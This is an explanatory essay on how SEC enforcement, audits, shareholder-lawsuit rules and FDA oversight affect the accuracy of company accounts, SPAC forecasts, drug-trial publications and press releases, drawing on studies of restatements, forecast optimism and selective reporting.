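The number of SEC cases is another possible measure of false reporting. According to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, cases about company reporting, auditing and accounting rose from 70 in fiscal year 2021 to 107 in 2023, then fell to 60 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30.

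The SEC (2026) reports that its cases of all kinds fell from 456 in fiscal 2025 to 348 in fiscal 2026. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports a steeper fall in cases against public companies and their subsidiaries, from 56 to 16, the fewest since the records began in fiscal 2010. Among these, cases about company reporting and disclosure fell from about 22 (39% of the 56) to 8 (half of the 16).

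Like any count of recorded errors, the number of SEC cases depends on the detection rate. It also depends on the share of detected violations that the SEC pursues. Suppose companies commit 300 violations, investigators find 100, and the SEC brings cases over 50. The number of cases would fall to 25 if companies committed half as many violations, or if they committed just as many and the SEC pursued a quarter of the detected violations instead of half.

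The timing suggests that the SEC's decisions explain most of the recent fall. The agency's leadership changed in January 2025, and Paul Atkins became its chair that April. According to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%*, the agency had filed 93% of its fiscal 2025 cases against public companies before the change. In Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*, which uses a narrower definition and calendar years, the SEC began only four accounting and auditing cases in the eight months after Atkins took office. It began 17 in the corresponding part of 2017 and 30 in that of 2021, also after new chairs arrived. Accounting cases usually concern reports that companies published years earlier, so a change of leadership can't have made those reports more accurate.

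In the SEC's results for fiscal 2025 (SEC, 2026), its new leaders explained the drop in cases by writing that their predecessors had rushed out cases before the presidential inauguration and wasted resources on violations that harmed no investors. They said they were now concentrating on fraud, where a case can take two years or more to build. A rush would make the months before January look unusually busy and the months after look quieter. Jones Day's *SEC enforcement in financial reporting and disclosure* also warns against reading too much into the figures. But the cases that the new leaders criticized by name were about unsaved messages, cryptocurrency registration and the definition of a securities dealer, so dropping cases like those doesn't explain why accounting cases fell. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) advises companies that lower numbers don't mean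 lower risk, partly because the firm's lawyers expect artificial intelligence to help the SEC spot anomalies earlier.

If executives come to believe the SEC is less likely to act, Becker's model predicts more misreporting. The increase would take years to appear in the number of cases, and a less active SEC would find less of the misreporting. Shareholders can still sue, and the threat of lawsuits affects what companies say about the future as well as the past.

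### Fewer faults in audits

The PCAOB's inspections are just as hard to interpret, because an audit can be seriously deficient even when the accounts are correct. Inspectors examine a selection of each large firm's audits and record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, when the auditor signed off without enough evidence.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025 at the four largest firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so none of these figures is a rate for audits in general. The largest firms' rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson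 Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and more than doubled over the next two years.

Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is sceptical. It calculates that the four firms' combined rate would have been 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four firms' inspection reports also have dates spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The post suggests that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation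 because the process is confidential.

Both explanations could be partly right. The rate had already fallen in 2024, under the previous leadership, so some of the improvement is probably real. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, presents the lower rates as progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), but cautions that inspections aren't meant to be a full assessment of a firm.

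### What an audit removes

Comparing a company's figures before and after the audit measures the effect of checking more directly. Researchers can rarely do this, because companies normally publish only the final version. *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2016) makes this comparison in China. The match is close to ideal, since both sets of figures describe the same company in the same year.

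They looked mainly at *accruals*, amounts that accountants record before any cash changes hands, such as revenue from a sale on credit. Accruals depend on judgment, so managers can inflate them more easily than a bank balance. Auditors' adjustments improved the quality of accruals and tended to lower them, which suggests that auditors were mostly removing overstatements. After the adjustments, earnings were also smoother and more persistent from year to year.

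But the audit adjustments did not reduce the well-known gap between the number of companies that report a tiny profit and the much smaller number that report a tiny loss. Many researchers take this gap as evidence that managers inflate their results slightly to avoid reporting a loss. Auditors may allow this because the amount is too small to count as material, even though it turns a loss into a profit. The gap may also have other causes and be a poor measure of manipulation. Lennox and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside China.

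Auditors also seem to correct more when managers have more reason to exaggerate. A company that buys another with its own shares has a motive to raise its share price, because it can then hand over fewer shares, whereas a company that pays cash does not. Lennox, Wang and Wu, in *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions*, compared the two kinds of buyer before and after their takeovers and found that auditors cut reported earnings by more just before takeovers paid for in shares. Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *What client and auditor attributes are associated with auditors' decision to require adjustments*, found that auditors were more likely to lower profits when a company's draft contained unusually high accruals of a kind managers control.

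These studies are better evidence about verification than about liability, because the managers who wrote the drafts already faced penalties for publishing false accounts, and the auditors still found overstatements to remove. But the drafts may not show what managers would have published without an audit. Some managers may inflate their first figures because they expect to bargain with the auditors, and others may overstate less because they know someone will check. Auditors can also be sued if they approve false accounts, so liability may be part of the reason they check carefully.

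Companies pay their own auditors, which can make auditors reluctant to embarrass a client. Lennox and Wu (2022), in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied a Chinese rule that made auditors publicly disclose weaknesses in their clients' internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and theft. The rule was meant to give investors more information, but Lennox and Wu argue that it increased conflict between auditors and clients, and that auditors then became less likely to find and correct misstatements, leaving more errors in the accounts.

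## Company statements when shareholder lawsuits are easier or harder to bring

The effect of liability is easier to separate from the effect of checking when studying company forecasts rather than audited accounts. Auditors have no records to check next year's sales against, and American lawmakers and judges have several times made it easier or harder for shareholders to sue over what companies say.

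### The safe harbor for forecasts

The main safe harbor for company forecasts comes from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed after complaints about baseless shareholder lawsuits. The safe harbor protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the warnings are inadequate, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, and proving recklessness is not enough.

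Suppose a battery maker predicts sales of $200 million, and its managers have ignored signs that a new factory will open late. Investors might win an ordinary fraud case by proving that the managers were reckless. Under the safe harbor, the claim could fail if the company clearly warned about factory delays, or if investors couldn't prove that the managers knew about the delay.

Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of a lawsuit publish more cautionary language, update it more from year to year and make it more readable. Companies add warnings when the risk rises but don't remove them when it falls, so the amount of caution in a report is a poor guide to the company's current legal risk.

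The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a private company first sells shares to the public. Rose (2023), in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, traces the usual justification to John Coates, then a senior SEC official. Coates argued that outsiders know unusually little about a company at that stage, so courts should examine its forecasts more strictly. In practice, the legal risk is so great that companies holding an IPO don't publish forecasts.

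Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbor for forecasts, but it did not exclude mergers. A private company could therefore publish forecasts and still go public by merging with a SPAC, which was already listed. Coates suggested that the IPO exclusion might cover these mergers too, but many companies and their advisers acted as if the safe harbor applied.

### Forecasts in SPAC mergers

In 2021, 613 SPACs went public, compared with 355 companies that held a traditional IPO. According to Rose, a SPAC's sponsors typically have about two years to find a business to buy. If they fail, the SPAC returns its investors' money and the sponsors get nothing. If they succeed, they usually keep a large stake that cost them very little, often 20% of the SPAC's shares. The sponsors therefore have a strong reason to make any available merger look attractive. The owners of the private business also gain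 from high forecasts, which can raise the price they receive.

For *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues collected the forecasts from two decades of SPAC mergers. In 80% of the mergers, the companies gave at least one financial forecast, nearly always including one for revenue. The forecasts extended almost four years ahead on average. In the published version, which covers 2004 to 2021, about a quarter of recent forecasts extended more than five years ahead.

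Companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, and the share was lower for forecasts that looked further ahead. If forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, companies would meet about half of them. The 35% suggests a clear bias towards optimism, though not necessarily dishonesty.

Many of the forecasts were too recent to check, so Blankespoor and colleagues also compared them with the growth that other companies had achieved. The SPAC companies predicted average revenue growth of 116% a year. Recent IPO companies had grown by 41% a year, and a matched sample of listed companies by 36%. A company with $10 million in revenue would reach about $218 million after four years at the predicted rate, but only about $40 million at the IPO companies' rate. To meet the average five-year forecast, a SPAC company would have had to grow faster than 97% of the IPO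 companies.

Dambra, Even-Tov and George, in *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?*, studied companies' investor presentations from 142 SPAC mergers between 2010 and 2020. More than 90% of the companies gave a forecast. The forecasts were too high on average compared with actual revenue over the two years after the merger, and the most ambitious were the furthest off.

Investors did not discount these claims enough. Share prices rose more when a company predicted faster growth, and small investors, but not large institutions, traded more heavily in its shares. Over the next two years, the companies with the highest forecasts had the worst share returns in a group that performed badly overall. Although the safe harbor was publicly known, many small investors seem to have considered the forecasts as reliable as other company statements.

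### Whether weaker liability caused the optimism

Companies choose how to go public, so the difference could come from the companies themselves. Dambra and colleagues note that those merging with SPACs tend to be younger and more speculative. A company with little revenue and an ambitious plan has more reason to publish the plan, and its growth rate can be high because its revenue starts near zero. The matched sample reduces this problem but can't account for everything that made a company prefer a SPAC. Rose adds that it is unclear how often the safe harbor was the deciding factor in that choice, and cites a news report in which many companies said the readily available money had attracted them.

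The companies' behavior after the merger is more informative. Blankespoor and colleagues found that only 38% gave any forecast in the following year, and those forecasts extended about seven months ahead on average, no further than other companies' forecasts. The businesses were the same, and as listed companies they could still use the safe harbor, but they no longer had to persuade shareholders to approve a deal. Blankespoor and colleagues conclude that the long forecasts before the merger had more to do with the SPAC setting than with the kind of company involved.

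This also makes it unlikely that the safe harbor alone produced the optimism. Ordinary listed companies have the same legal protection but rarely publish forecasts more than one or two years ahead. In Becker's terms, a SPAC merger combined a small expected penalty with an unusually large gain from exaggeration, and most of that gain disappeared once the merger was complete.

The best comparison would be with forecasts from American IPO companies, but full liability led nearly all of them to publish no forecasts rather than accurate ones. A count of false statements would miss this effect. IPO companies in other countries do publish forecasts, and most of the 22 studies in a review cited by Blankespoor and colleagues found those forecasts too optimistic. Companies may therefore exaggerate whenever they go public, whichever route they take.

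### The SEC's 2024 rule

The SEC decided to treat the two routes more alike. Its commissioners voted three to two on January 24, 2024, to adopt new SPAC rules, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024). The rules, which took effect that July, withdrew the safe harbor from SPACs and required companies to disclose more about the forecasts they use in these mergers.

The SPAC rules may not last. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Says Rules on Blank-Check Companies to Be Reviewed* (2025) reported that in July 2025 SEC chair Paul Atkins called them "rather controversial" and said the agency would review them. The main proposals listed in WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026), from July 2026, include optional half-yearly reporting and repeal of the climate disclosure rules, but not repeal of the SPAC rules, so the SPAC rules appear to be still in force.

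The rules also change which companies choose a SPAC, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not reveal their effect. Yuchi Yao, a finance researcher, tried to solve this problem with a simulation, described in *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Yao first used a language model to classify the sentences in 709 conference calls about SPAC mergers. About 12% of the sentences were about the future, and most of these gave specific plans or targets. For example, when the electric carmaker Polestar merged with a SPAC, its managers gave launch years for three planned models, and the timetable proved too optimistic for two of them.

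In the simulation, forecasts help experienced investors, who can question a detailed plan and use it to reject weak companies. But less experienced investors may take an optimistic plan too literally and rescue a deal that the experts would have turned down. When Yao applied the model to 6,592 large private companies, removing the safe harbor prevented 115 weak mergers. Each merger would have cost less experienced investors about $50 million, for a total of $5.75 billion. Removing the safe harbor also reduced the value of the private companies by about $9.80 billion, because some took longer to raise public money and others lost the chance. The net cost was about $4.05 billion.

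The exact figure of $5.75 billion deserves little weight, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how investors learn from forecasts and leaves out what the same investors gain from stronger deals. The simulation also measures money rather than whether forecasts are truthful. More usefully, it shows that investors lose useful information when companies are deterred from making forecasts, even if many of those forecasts are too optimistic, because careful readers can learn from a plan they don't fully believe. Yao suggests that regulators could instead make companies publish their key assumptions and describe what would happen if things went badly.

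### More forecasts after the 1995 reform

At first, regulators and lawyers thought the 1995 safe harbor had changed little. SEC staff wrote in an early report that companies had been reluctant to publish many more forecasts. In a law review article on the Act's first two and a half years, Rosen concluded that it had "wholly failed" to encourage them.

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) counted the forecasts of 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and reached a different conclusion. After the reform, more of the companies forecast their earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was largest among companies at high risk of a lawsuit, as we would expect if the reform caused it. But the Act applied nationwide, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with,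 and the technology boom of the late 1990s may have given these companies more good news to share.

Weaker liability led companies to issue more forecasts, but the forecasts did not become more biased or significantly less accurate.

This could be because many of the lawsuits that the Act discouraged had done little to punish false statements. In *Do the Merits Matter More?*, Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007) found no relationship between lawsuit outcomes and their measures of accounting problems before the Act, but found one afterwards. The evidence is mixed, though, because unusual share sales by insiders predicted outcomes only before the Act.

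The accuracy of lawsuits matters because a lie is only deterred by the *extra* risk it creates. If *p*₁ is the chance that a company pays the penalty *L* after lying, and *p*₀ is the chance that it pays after telling the truth, the expected penalty for lying is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

Suppose the penalty is $5 million and the chance of paying it is 10% for companies that lie and 8% for honest ones. Lying then adds only $100,000 to a company's expected costs. If a reform removes most of the weak lawsuits, so that the chances fall to 9% and 1%, lying adds $400,000. Companies would face fewer lawsuits but have a stronger reason to be truthful.

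### The Silicon Graphics ruling

The 1995 Act also requires investors to set out strong evidence of scienter when they file a lawsuit, before they can demand a company's internal documents. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, interpreted this requirement more strictly than any other appeals court. On July 2, 1999, in a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics, it held that investors must present facts that strongly suggest "deliberate recklessness".

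The ruling made a good natural experiment because it surprised companies in the Ninth Circuit and left companies elsewhere largely unaffected. It was a surprise because the Ninth Circuit had been one of the easiest places to bring such a lawsuit. Courts usually hear these cases where a company has its headquarters, so managers in California knew that the new standard applied to them. After the ruling, the number of shareholder class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many investors, fell by 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in other regions.

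In a separate study, also called *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues matched 467 western companies with 467 similar companies outside the region and followed them from four years before the ruling to four years after. An American Accounting Association press release, *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), gives the details. Both groups had published forecasts about equally often before the ruling. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 earnings forecasts a year and the others 3.5.

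A ruling that made lawsuits harder to bring led to fewer forecasts, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found after the 1995 reform. The drop was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. A company that knows its profits will disappoint can reduce its legal risk by saying so early, because fewer people will then buy its shares at too high a price. When lawsuits become less likely, the company has less reason to warn them.

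Other changes in the law support this result. A 2007 Supreme Court decision reversed the Ninth Circuit's strict approach and made the standard more uniform across the country, and western companies became more likely to publish forecasts again. Houston and colleagues also found that Nevada companies published fewer forecasts after the state weakened liability in 2001. Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019), in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied *Morrison*, a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that stopped people who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in American courts. Companies with more of these shareholders cut their voluntary disclosure more. But the reduction did not depend on whether the news was good or bad, so the wish to warn investors early can't be the whole explanation.

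### Less accurate accounts after the ruling

The ruling may also have made companies' accounts less accurate. Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, found that restatements increased among western companies relative to others. The increase was concentrated in companies that were most likely to face lawsuits with merit and whose share prices had reacted worst to the ruling. Investors in those companies may have suspected that managers would take advantage of it.

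Hopkins used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of companies that misreport rises from 4% to 9% in the west and from 4% to 7% elsewhere. The three-percentage-point increase elsewhere presumably reflects the economy or other national changes, so Hopkins would attribute only the remaining two points in the west to the ruling. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The technology boom ended in 2000, soon after the ruling, and many of the western companies were technology companies.

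*Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* (Hopkins, 2012), an earlier version of the research, counted only restatements that looked intentional, for example because the company mentioned fraud or the SEC opened an investigation. Compared with similar companies elsewhere, large companies in industries that often face lawsuits became nearly 3% (apparently percentage points) more likely to issue such a restatement. They also began to record revenue more aggressively, by an average of 3.7% of quarterly revenue.

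Neither result is conclusive. Before statistical adjustment, the share of accounts that companies later restated had roughly doubled both inside and outside the region, so the finding on restatements depends on how well the adjustments work. The western companies had also recorded unusually little discretionary revenue before the ruling, and afterwards they rose to the level of other companies. Hopkins interprets this change as opportunism, partly because investors began to react less to surprisingly high revenue, but that drop in reaction mostly disappears when the analysis covers a shorter period. The old lawsuits may have made honest companies too cautious as well as restraining dishonest ones.

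In a study of how lawsuits affect companies' decisions to leave the stock market, Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2020) found no sign that the same ruling led managers to manipulate earnings excessively. *The Impact of Litigation Risk on the Commission and Detection of Financial Misreporting* (2026) notes that undetected misreporting complicates all such studies. Lawsuits help expose false accounts, so if fewer lawsuits lead to more misreporting, some of the increase could go undetected.

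A small effect on accounts would not be surprising. Research cited in Hopkins's draft found that individual directors and executives paid only about 0.4% of settlement money, while companies and their insurers paid most of the rest. Gary Winnick, the founder of the telecoms company Global Crossing, personally paid $55 million, one of the largest such payments, but he had made more than $730 million by selling shares before the company collapsed.

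### State laws against derivative suits

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf, usually for mismanagement or self-dealing, and any damages go to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted laws that require shareholders to first ask the board to bring the case. Most of the board's members are often defendants, so boards usually refuse, and judges then typically dismiss the lawsuit.

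Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, studied laws that made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring, which states adopted in different years. After their state adopted such a law, companies published more earnings forecasts, voluntarily announced more events, and wrote longer discussions of their results. Good and bad news increased by similar amounts. The forecasts also became more accurate, and the companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. On this evidence, fear of lawsuits had reduced both the quantity and the quality of what companies published.

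But the laws may not have reduced lawsuits much. Bourveau and colleagues cite an estimate that derivative suits fell by a third. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, found no meaningful effect on these suits between 1996 and 2015, and no effect on voluntary disclosure or aggressive accounting. If they are right, we can't use these laws to learn what happens when liability falls.

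The disagreement continues. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that managers made more profitable trades in their own companies' shares after the laws, and were more likely to sell before bad news, which suggests the laws had some effect. But derivative suits mainly punish managers' misconduct, not false statements in particular, so they are less relevant to text under liability than the Silicon Graphics ruling is.

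### Why the results conflict

All the legal changes below were supposed to make lawsuits harder or less rewarding.

| Change in the law | Study | Quantity of disclosure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 reform | Johnson and colleagues | More forecasts | Forecast errors unchanged |
| 1999 Silicon Graphics ruling | Houston and colleagues | Fewer forecasts | Not reported |
| 1999 Silicon Graphics ruling | Hopkins | Not reported | More restatements |
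| 1999 Silicon Graphics ruling | Brogaard and colleagues | Not reported | No excessive earnings manipulation |
| 2010 *Morrison* ruling | Naughton and colleagues | Less disclosure | Not reported |
| State laws on derivative suits | Bourveau and colleagues | More disclosure | Better forecasts and accounts |
| State laws on derivative suits | Donelson and colleagues | No change | No change in aggressive accounting |

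The findings on quantity may conflict because the two legal changes protected companies in different ways. The 1995 safe harbor specifically reduced the risk of publishing a forecast, so companies published more forecasts. The Silicon Graphics ruling protected companies more broadly, including those that kept making cheerful statements while hiding bad news, so they had less need to publish warnings. Liability can therefore encourage or discourage disclosure, depending on whether managers are more afraid of speaking or of staying quiet. This explanation is incomplete, because the 1995 Act also made other kinds of shareholder lawsuit harder.

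The studies disagree about accuracy too. In *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, Dong and Zhang (2019) found that western companies' voluntary disclosures fell in both quality and quantity when lawsuits became harder to bring, and rose in both when lawsuits became easier. That contradicts Bourveau and colleagues, and is hard to reconcile with the unchanged forecast errors after 1995. Donelson and colleagues' doubts about the state laws make the western evidence somewhat stronger, but none of these studies shows a large and undisputed improvement in accuracy from liability.

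The time it takes to expose a false statement could explain part of the pattern. Hopkins points out in a draft paper that investors can check an ordinary earnings forecast within months, when the company reports its earnings, while a false accounting estimate can stay hidden for years. Managers who make short forecasts therefore risk embarrassment even if nobody can sue them. A SPAC company's four-year forecast could not be checked that soon, and its shareholders had to vote on the merger long before they could know whether the forecast was right.

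Future research may be able to study companies that require investors to take securities claims to private arbitration instead of court. In September 2025 the SEC said that such a requirement would not lead it to hold up a share offering. These companies could face far fewer class actions while the rules against false statements stay the same. But they would be choosing the weaker liability for themselves, as companies did when they merged with SPACs.

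## Drug trials: what regulators hold and what journals and press releases say

Drug trials allow a closer comparison than share offerings do, because people write several accounts of the same experiment for different readers. Before a trial begins, the company sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which drugs can be sold in the United States. The plan names a *primary outcome*, the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked, such as the change in a depression score after eight weeks. After the trials, the company applies for approval, and FDA staff write their own review of the application.

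The company must also enter the results of many trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US government registry. The researchers may then describe the trial in a medical journal, and the company may announce the results, or the FDA's decision, in a press release.

The legal risk depends on the document. Lying in the application is a crime under section 1001, which covers false statements to the government. Companies that break the separate law on the registry face fines of up to $10,000 a day. A press release can lead to a securities fraud lawsuit if the company has public shareholders. A journal article is mostly ordinary text, although editors can retract it.

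### Antidepressants in FDA reviews and in journals

To get a new drug approved, a company has to give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures, but it doesn't have to publish them in journals. In 2008 Erick Turner and other researchers compared FDA records with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants. About 94% of the trials in journals looked positive, meaning the drug seemed to beat a placebo (a dummy pill) by more than chance would explain. FDA reviewers had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

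Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They called a trial transparently reported if a journal article about it agreed with the FDA's verdict. A trial failed this test if it went unpublished, or if the article made a negative result look positive.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
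|---|---|---|
| Trials (patients) | 74 (12,564) | 30 (13,747) |
| Positive trials reported transparently | Nearly all | 15 of 15 |
| Negative trials reported transparently | 11% | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect size, FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

An *effect size* expresses the benefit of a drug in a unit that researchers can compare across trials with different questionnaires. Turner and colleagues used a version called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

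*g* = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores vary. Suppose it is 8 points on a depression scale. The FDA figure for the newer drugs, 0.24, then means that patients on the drug improved by about 1.9 points more than patients on placebo. The journal figure of 0.29 means 2.3 points. For the older drugs, the same calculation gives 2.5 points in the FDA reviews and 3.3 in the journals, so journal readers would have overestimated the benefit by about a third.

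Most of this exaggeration doesn't require a false statement. The FDA reviewed seven trials of vilazodone and judged two of them positive. Only those two appeared in journals, so a doctor who read every published trial would have seen two successes and no failures, even if both articles were accurate in every detail. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA reviews.

The reporting of two desvenlafaxine trials was less innocent. Each trial had failed on its primary outcome. The only article about them pooled their results and used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant benefit. The abstract gave the pooled result, but the two separate failures did not appear until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the original method, the effect size was 0.10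 and could easily have been due to chance.

The gap for the newer drugs is also less certain than the gap for the older drugs. Turner and colleagues could not formally test whether it was larger than chance would produce, because both averages come from the same trials. When they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared, with an effect size of 0.33 in both the FDA data and the journals. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so this count leaves out many of the failures that companies had a reason to hide. The matching effect sizes show that journals were reliable about the successful doses.

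Transparency did improve. All the trials of the two drugs approved in 2013 passed the test, including five with negative results. Turner and colleagues also cite evidence of a smaller bias of the same kind in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety. Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case because their benefits are modest, so a trial often fails even when the drug works.

### Serious side effects in the registry and in journals

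Turner and colleagues measured only whether the drugs worked. For harms, the best comparison is between journals and the registry. Since 2009, American law has required companies to list a trial's serious adverse events, such as deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities, in the registry.

*Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) examined 594 randomly chosen drug trials with results in the registry. Half had no journal article. The researchers compared the registry entry with the article for 202 trials that had both. The registry gave complete figures for serious adverse events in each group of patients for 99% of these trials, and the articles did so for 63%.

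Some articles may have left these events out because there weren't any. In *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), the same research group addressed this possibility by looking at 300 trials for which the registry listed at least one serious adverse event. Again, 202 had a matching article. Of these articles, 26 did not mention serious adverse events, and four more reported that there had been none. For six of these 30 trials, the registry listed more than 100 serious adverse events.

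Another 139 articles gave a total for each group, but 44 of those totals disagreed with the registry, and the article's figure was usually lower. The researchers say they don't know which figure was right. The registry might contain mistakes too, so these studies are better evidence about completeness than about accuracy.

The 99% figure also leaves out companies that broke the law by posting nothing, because Riveros and colleagues sampled only trials with posted results. Compliance was low at the time. It is fairer to say that companies that posted results nearly always filled in this part of the entry.

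On some points, journal articles were more complete than registry entries. Riveros and colleagues found the number of people assessed for eligibility in 65% of articles but only 1% of registry entries, and the number who received their assigned treatment in 40% of articles and 14% of entries. These figures help readers judge whether the two groups of patients were comparable.

The registry has also been unreliable about deaths. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* (2016) checked the registry's results for 100 trials of newly approved drugs against the FDA's reviews. The results for primary outcomes matched in 78% of cases, and most of the differences were under 10%. But of the 62 trials with at least one death in either source, the researchers could compare only 25, and the two sources disagreed about 17 of those. Often they couldn't compare the sources because FDA reviewers had combined deaths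 and side effects from several trials. The reviews also gave results for only 19% of the secondary outcomes in the registry. An FDA review is therefore a good check on whether a drug worked, but an incomplete one on deaths, side effects and secondary outcomes.

The problem with deaths arose partly because the registry's form had no separate place for them until a new rule took effect in January 2017, as *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* explains. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of 45 hay fever trials, shows the effect of adding one. Of the 35 trials completed before the rule, 4 had information about deaths in the registry and 17 had it in the journal article. Of the 10 completed afterwards, all had it in the registry and 4 had it in the article. Most of the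 new entries presumably recorded that nobody had died. The numbers are small, but the registry had been clearly worse than the journals on deaths and became clearly better after the rule.

The size of the registry's advantage also depends on what researchers count. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* covers 92 trials in knee replacement. The registry gave a higher number of *patients* with serious adverse events in 39% of them, and the article gave a higher number in 3%. For the number of *events*, which is larger because one patient can have several, the registry was higher in 32% and the article in 26%. Neither source gave the number of events in 38% of the trials.

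The two sources still often differ. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* found that the registry and the journals differed on serious adverse events in 72% of COVID-19 drug trials and on deaths in 59%. The study used only registry versions already public when the article came out, so later corrections to the registry can't explain the differences.

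### What companies announce after a rejection

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* listing the reasons. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account. Europe's drug regulator, by contrast, has to publish its reasons, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

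FDA staff were among the few people who could compare the letters with what companies told the public. In 2015, Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner, and five colleagues published *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, which covered 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013. They split each letter into separate statements about what was wrong and looked for matching statements in the company's press releases.

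Companies issued no press release about 18% of the FDA's rejection letters. For another 21%, they issued one that matched none of the FDA's reasons. Overall, the releases matched 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14%, as Gaffney (2015) reported in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*. The rate was similar for statements about safety (15%) and whether the drug worked (16%).

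The 14% figure makes the omissions look somewhat worse than they were, because a letter contained about 11 statements on average and nobody expects a press release to repeat every one. Companies were more forthcoming about some of the most important news. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and companies disclosed this for 19 of them (59%). But seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned it.

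Lurie said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections* (2015) that what the companies published was "typically accurate". The problem was mostly what they left out, as in Bronston's testimony.

Many of these companies were writing under securities law, which gave them more reason to avoid false statements than to volunteer damaging facts. After the *Macquarie* ruling, investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a company's complete silence about a letter. They might be able to sue a company that blamed a factory problem and left out the deaths, but they would first have to find out what was in the letter.

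### Listed and private companies

A study of another kind of FDA letter allows a rough comparison between companies with and without public shareholders. If an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA sends a *refuse-to-file letter* within about two months. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters from 2008 to 2017. The companies disclosed only 16 of the letters and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons (5%), and none published a whole letter.

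Companies with shares on American exchanges disclosed 14 of their 42 letters (33%), while private companies disclosed 1 of 35 (3%), and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Smaller companies also disclosed more often than large ones (22% against 10%). We would expect this pattern if securities law encouraged disclosure, because a refusal is more likely to be material to a company with one product than to a company with fifty.

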